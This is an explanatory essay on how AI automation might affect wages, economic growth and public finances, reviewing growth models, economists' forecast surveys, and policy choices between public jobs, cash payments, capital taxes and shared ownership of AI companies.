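*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens as AI gets close to being able to do everything. The economy in the model needs many different tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do a share Φ of them. On the tasks machines can do, one unit of capital does as much work as one person.

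Suppose there is one unit of labour and four units of capital, *K*. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output is

*Y* = 1 / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)

and the wage is (*Y* × (1 − Φ))². These numbers are illustrative, but the formulas are Korinek and Suh's:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
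| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Because the economy needs both kinds of task, the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. But automation also crowds people into fewer tasks. Beyond about 55% automation, this second effect is stronger and wages fall.

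People are no longer scarce once machines can do 80% of tasks, because machines also make up 80% of the total workforce. If machines learn any more tasks, some people will have to compete with them directly, and employers will pay a person only what a machine would cost for the same work. Wages therefore collapse while a fifth of tasks still require people.

More capital can prevent this. With 19 units of capital instead of four, the wage at 80% automation would be about 7.4 instead of 1, because labor would again be scarce. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation spreads to new tasks faster than firms can build the machines to do them, wages fall.

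They simulated four versions of this race, starting from an economy where labour receives 66% of income:

- If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely.
- If automation becomes complete after 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the end. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
- If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
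- If machines quickly learn most tasks but a long tail remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated.

With Korinek and Suh's inputs, the collapse leaves wages about 64% below where they started. The 18% growth rate depends heavily on their assumption that a unit of capital produces half its own value each year. If it produced 30%, growth would be 8%. The basic model treats all workers alike. When they let skills differ, a shrinking group of star workers earned ever more while most workers lost out.

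### Growth from copying workers

The economy has historically been unable to grow much faster than 2% or 3% a year, partly because it can't produce workers the way it produces machines. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anybody soon has idle machines. AI that can replace workers removes this limit, even if it's no cleverer than the people it replaces.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, start with the extreme case where machines can do everything people can:

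*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

In this model, output is *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of people, and *A* and *B* measure how productive each machine and each person is. Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to pay for half of another one, owners reinvest 40% of that, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05) without any new inventions. People's share of income, *BL*/(*AK* + *BL*), falls towards zero because *K* keeps growing while *L* doesn't.

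In this case, wages stay at *B* while the owners of machines get richer. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly, for much the same reason that immigrants with different skills can raise the total pay of native workers. But wages can fall if owners move capital out of the equipment people work with and into robots. They can also fall if land and other natural resources become scarce because more machines are using them. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory alone can't settle what happens to wages.

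Growth could accelerate further because copied workers can also do research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that this can happen even if discoveries are hard to make. Across the US economy, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by only about 25%. But if an economy can also double its workers and machines, output rises to about 2.5 times its previous level, enough to fund more than the next doubling.

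Software progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if returns to research are above 1, but the whole economy can accelerate with returns of about 0.32. Those returns would be just enough even if scarce land meant that doubling everything else raised output by only about 60%. Until around 1900, higher output had a similar effect by supporting a larger population, which produced more ideas. This ended when richer families started having fewer children.

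Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for output to grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, without any technological progress. If *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, one AI worker must cost no more than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

They put the cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, a historically ordinary savings rate of 20% is enough. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. An AI that needed ten times as much computation would cost $150,000 and miss the threshold at any realistic savings rate.

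Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, but he and Besiroglu thought there was about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. Both views can be true because AI workers with ordinary human abilities could transform the economy if there were billions of them.

### What could hold growth back

These models need AI that can replace people across nearly the whole economy. Near-human AI can do most cognitive work, but plumbing, nursing and much of construction would still need people until robots can do them. If a fifth of all work still needed people and every product needed some of that work, output could rise at most fivefold, however many machines there were.

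A fivefold rise in output would still be a huge change. It requires growth of about 5.5% a year over 30 years, or about 17% a year over ten. Bottlenecks from unautomated tasks limit how far output can rise, but not necessarily how fast. The same tasks that rule out explosive growth also tend to help workers, because people are then the scarce input, and wages would stay high for those able to do them.

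*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises Charles Jones's argument that such "weak links" could prevent the acceleration people expect from automating both production and research. Jones also points out that output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, despite electricity and computers. This is good evidence that a powerful technology needn't raise the growth rate, but weaker evidence about AI that can replace workers, because electricity could not replace them.

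Governments could also slow growth by restricting what AI may do. Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection seriously but think such restrictions would probably require lasting cooperation between countries, because any country that allowed more automation would gain so much. In the shorter term, one country's licensing rules can easily delay AI doctors by a decade without other countries' agreement.

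Some people will prefer a human priest, childminder or footballer even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh found that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after machines can do everything, but nobody knows how many there would be. Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses and sailing boats never fell to zero after engines replaced them, though that offers little reassurance to people who would need such jobs to make a living.

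In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger (2026) asks what the economy would do with so much extra output. Somebody has to buy it, and people who have lost their jobs can't buy much. The growth models mostly avoid this problem because owners reinvest in more machines, chips and power stations. This investment could keep demand high for a while, as data-centre construction does now, but eventually someone must want what the machines produce.

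These objections concern how widely AI can replace people, not whether it far exceeds human ability, so large disruption is possible even without an intelligence explosion. If human-level AI became cheap and reliable, and firms used it widely, it could change wages more than any technology since industrialisation.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect much less growth than the growth models suggest. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US growth of only 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

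The survey also asked about a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what they expected if it happened:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth in productivity | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
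| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

AI explains only part of the fall to 55%. Economists expected 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progressed slowly, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, so rapid progress accounts for only about four points. But they were very unsure, and the middle 80% of forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 45.5% to 61%. Clerks and customer service workers were among those they most expected to lose jobs by 2030.

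Growth of 3.5% is surprisingly low for a world where machines outperform people at most tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth is five times as high once automation is complete. Economists may be right that laws, habits and the remaining human tasks would hold growth back for decades. They may also have anchored on past growth rates, which have usually been a good guide. The survey ended before METR estimated that AI had helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, so economists would probably now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance.

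But that might not change their growth forecasts much. Differences between the scenarios for AI's abilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts (Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026)). Economists disagree far more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and better benchmark scores can't resolve that disagreement.

Berger is fairly confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as at least as bad as 2009 to 2013 but longer. He expects particular jobs to change over years and probably decades, sometimes rapidly, with falling pay and costly moves for the workers affected. He notes that software developers' share of American employment has risen over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than almost anyone else's.

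### Three versions of the next ten years

The table compares slow adoption, rapid adoption at human level, and an intelligence explosion. The second-to-last row gives the comparison with published work, and everything else is illustrative. Output starts at 100 and labour's share at 50%, close to its current level. In the last column, growth stays at 2.5% for three years and then jumps to 30%.

| | Slow adoption | Rapid adoption at human level | Intelligence explosion |
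|---|---|---|---|
| Growth a year | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5%, then 30% |
| Output after ten years | 128 | 259 | 676 |
| Labour share after ten years | 48% | 25% | 5% |
| Total pay compared with today | up 23% | up 30% | down 32% |
| Who loses first | Young applicants for office jobs | Experienced office workers, soon after the young | Nearly everyone who works at a computer, then manual workers as robots improve |
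| Published figures for comparison | 2.5% growth, median forecast (Karger and colleagues) | 3.3% growth in 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger); 18% after full automation (Korinek and Suh) | Above 30%, the threshold for explosive growth (Erdil and Besiroglu) |
| Time to adapt | Decades, so many people can retire from shrinking occupations | A few years, enough to retrain once | Months to a few years |

In the middle column, total pay rises faster than under slow adoption, even though labour's share of income halves. Total pay would fall only if that share dropped below about 19%. But most people's pay can fall while total pay rises, if the gains go to a minority whose skills AI can't yet replace. In the last column, total pay would rise if labour's share were above 7.4%, and nobody can forecast the share that precisely.

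The speed of the change matters as much as the final result. As Dynan and colleagues explain, if demand for a skill declines gradually, older workers retire and younger ones choose something else, so few people lose their jobs. The same decline within three years would force many workers to start again in mid-career. In studies of earlier layoffs, workers often earned less for years afterwards. A decade after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working.

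### Jobs or cash

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, wants full employment to be the main goal if AI destroys many jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sperling (2026) argues in *On AI* that work gives people purpose and social contact, and that workers can demand better pay only when employers compete for them. He also worries that sending everyone an equal payment would use up the money needed to create jobs.

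Some evidence suggests that people value work for more than the pay. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67% thought a world where robots did most jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal monthly payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

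The United States did this during the 1930s, when the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration each employed about 3 million people, in a labour force of about 50 million. Roosevelt chose jobs even though his aides told him that sending cheques could be considerably cheaper. Sperling cites research finding that people who took part in the Corps lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

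A modern programme would have to be different, because construction now needs skilled workers and expensive equipment. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit it better, because much of it needs little training and many families can't afford enough of it. But some laid-off accountants wouldn't want to be carers or wouldn't be good at it. The government could also end up competing with private employers, or paying people for work that machines do better. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Congressman Greg Casar proposes a mass employment programme because he assumes unemployment could reach the levels of the Great Depression. A programme of that size would be hard to justify while unemployment is 4.1%, the rate Sperling gave in November.

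The main alternative is to give people money. *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) argues that rich countries already know how to support people without jobs. Most Americans aren't working at any given time, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or out of work, and more productive technology makes it easier to support them. The methods exist, but American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's pay for 26 weeks, which does little for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

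A universal basic income would pay everyone regardless of work or need. It would reach people whom other programmes miss, and nobody would have to prove that AI took their job. But Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, almost as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. By comparison, ten million public jobs at an illustrative $60,000 each, including overheads, would cost $600 billion. Basic income therefore makes most sense if so few people can find work that targeting the payments would save little money.

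For slower change, wage insurance may be better than either. Under an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, people aged 50 and over who took a worse-paid job could receive half the difference for up to two years. Researchers found that eligibility substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. The programme has been closed to new job losses since mid-2022, and wage insurance only helps people who can find another job.

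Retraining was the most popular policy in Karger and colleagues' survey. Its record is mixed, though programmes that prepare people for particular local industries have raised earnings considerably. One study of workers hurt by trade found that retraining's benefit to annual earnings had faded after ten years, perhaps because technology kept changing. If AI progresses quickly, new skills could lose their value much sooner.

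### Taxing and sharing the gains

Providing people with jobs or cash takes public money, and AI could reduce the usual source of it, taxes on wages. Governments tax wages more heavily than most income from capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of American households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, but assume a rate of only about 15% on the extra capital income that AI would bring them. If $100 of income moves from the higher rate to the lower one, the government loses about $11.

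The effect on public debt is large. In one scenario, AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, and after 30 years federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise be. In another, AI adds a full point but all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and debt is again lower by 49% of GDP. If workers in the top fifth shared that income, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

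So taxing capital more heavily is an obvious response. The usual objections are that it discourages saving and investment, and that owners can move their money abroad. These objections are stronger when growth depends on building machines. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, for example, AI workers costing $15,000 each could support 30% growth if the economy saved 25% of its output, but not if a tax reduced saving to 15%. Some people would welcome slower growth if it gave workers more time. Others propose taxing consumption instead, so that wealthy owners pay when they spend but not when they reinvest.

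A tax on computing power is narrower. It would raise money from the industry that gains most, and would slow automation somewhat by making AI more expensive compared with people. But it would tax a hospital's use of AI to find tumours as heavily as a call centre's use of it to replace staff. Firms can also move data centres to countries without the tax, and would have an incentive to disguise what their chips are doing.

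Governments could instead give the public a share of the companies. A sovereign wealth fund could hold the shares and pay everyone a dividend, or each person could hold shares directly in an individual account. Ownership is harder than a tax for a later government to reverse or for companies to avoid. People may also see the income as theirs by right. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026) proposes a broader "AI Homestead" policy that would help workers build wealth through training, new businesses, rights over their data and local access to computing.

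Politicians might use a fund to reward favoured companies. A fund that bought only publicly traded shares would miss much of the growth in AI companies before they went public, but one that invested in start-ups would sometimes lose money visibly. If the government borrowed to buy the shares, it would be betting on the stock market. If people had individual accounts instead, some would sell too early or invest badly.

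Shared ownership would also pay very little at first. Erdil and Besiroglu put America's capital at $70 trillion. If a fund owned a tenth of that and earned 4% a year, it could pay a dividend of about $800 per person. The dividend would rise to about $8,000 if AI made the capital ten times as valuable, so the fund would work a bit like insurance, paying most when capital gains most. But the government would miss most of those gains if it bought shares after investors had priced them in, so it would have to start buying before it knew how many workers AI would displace.
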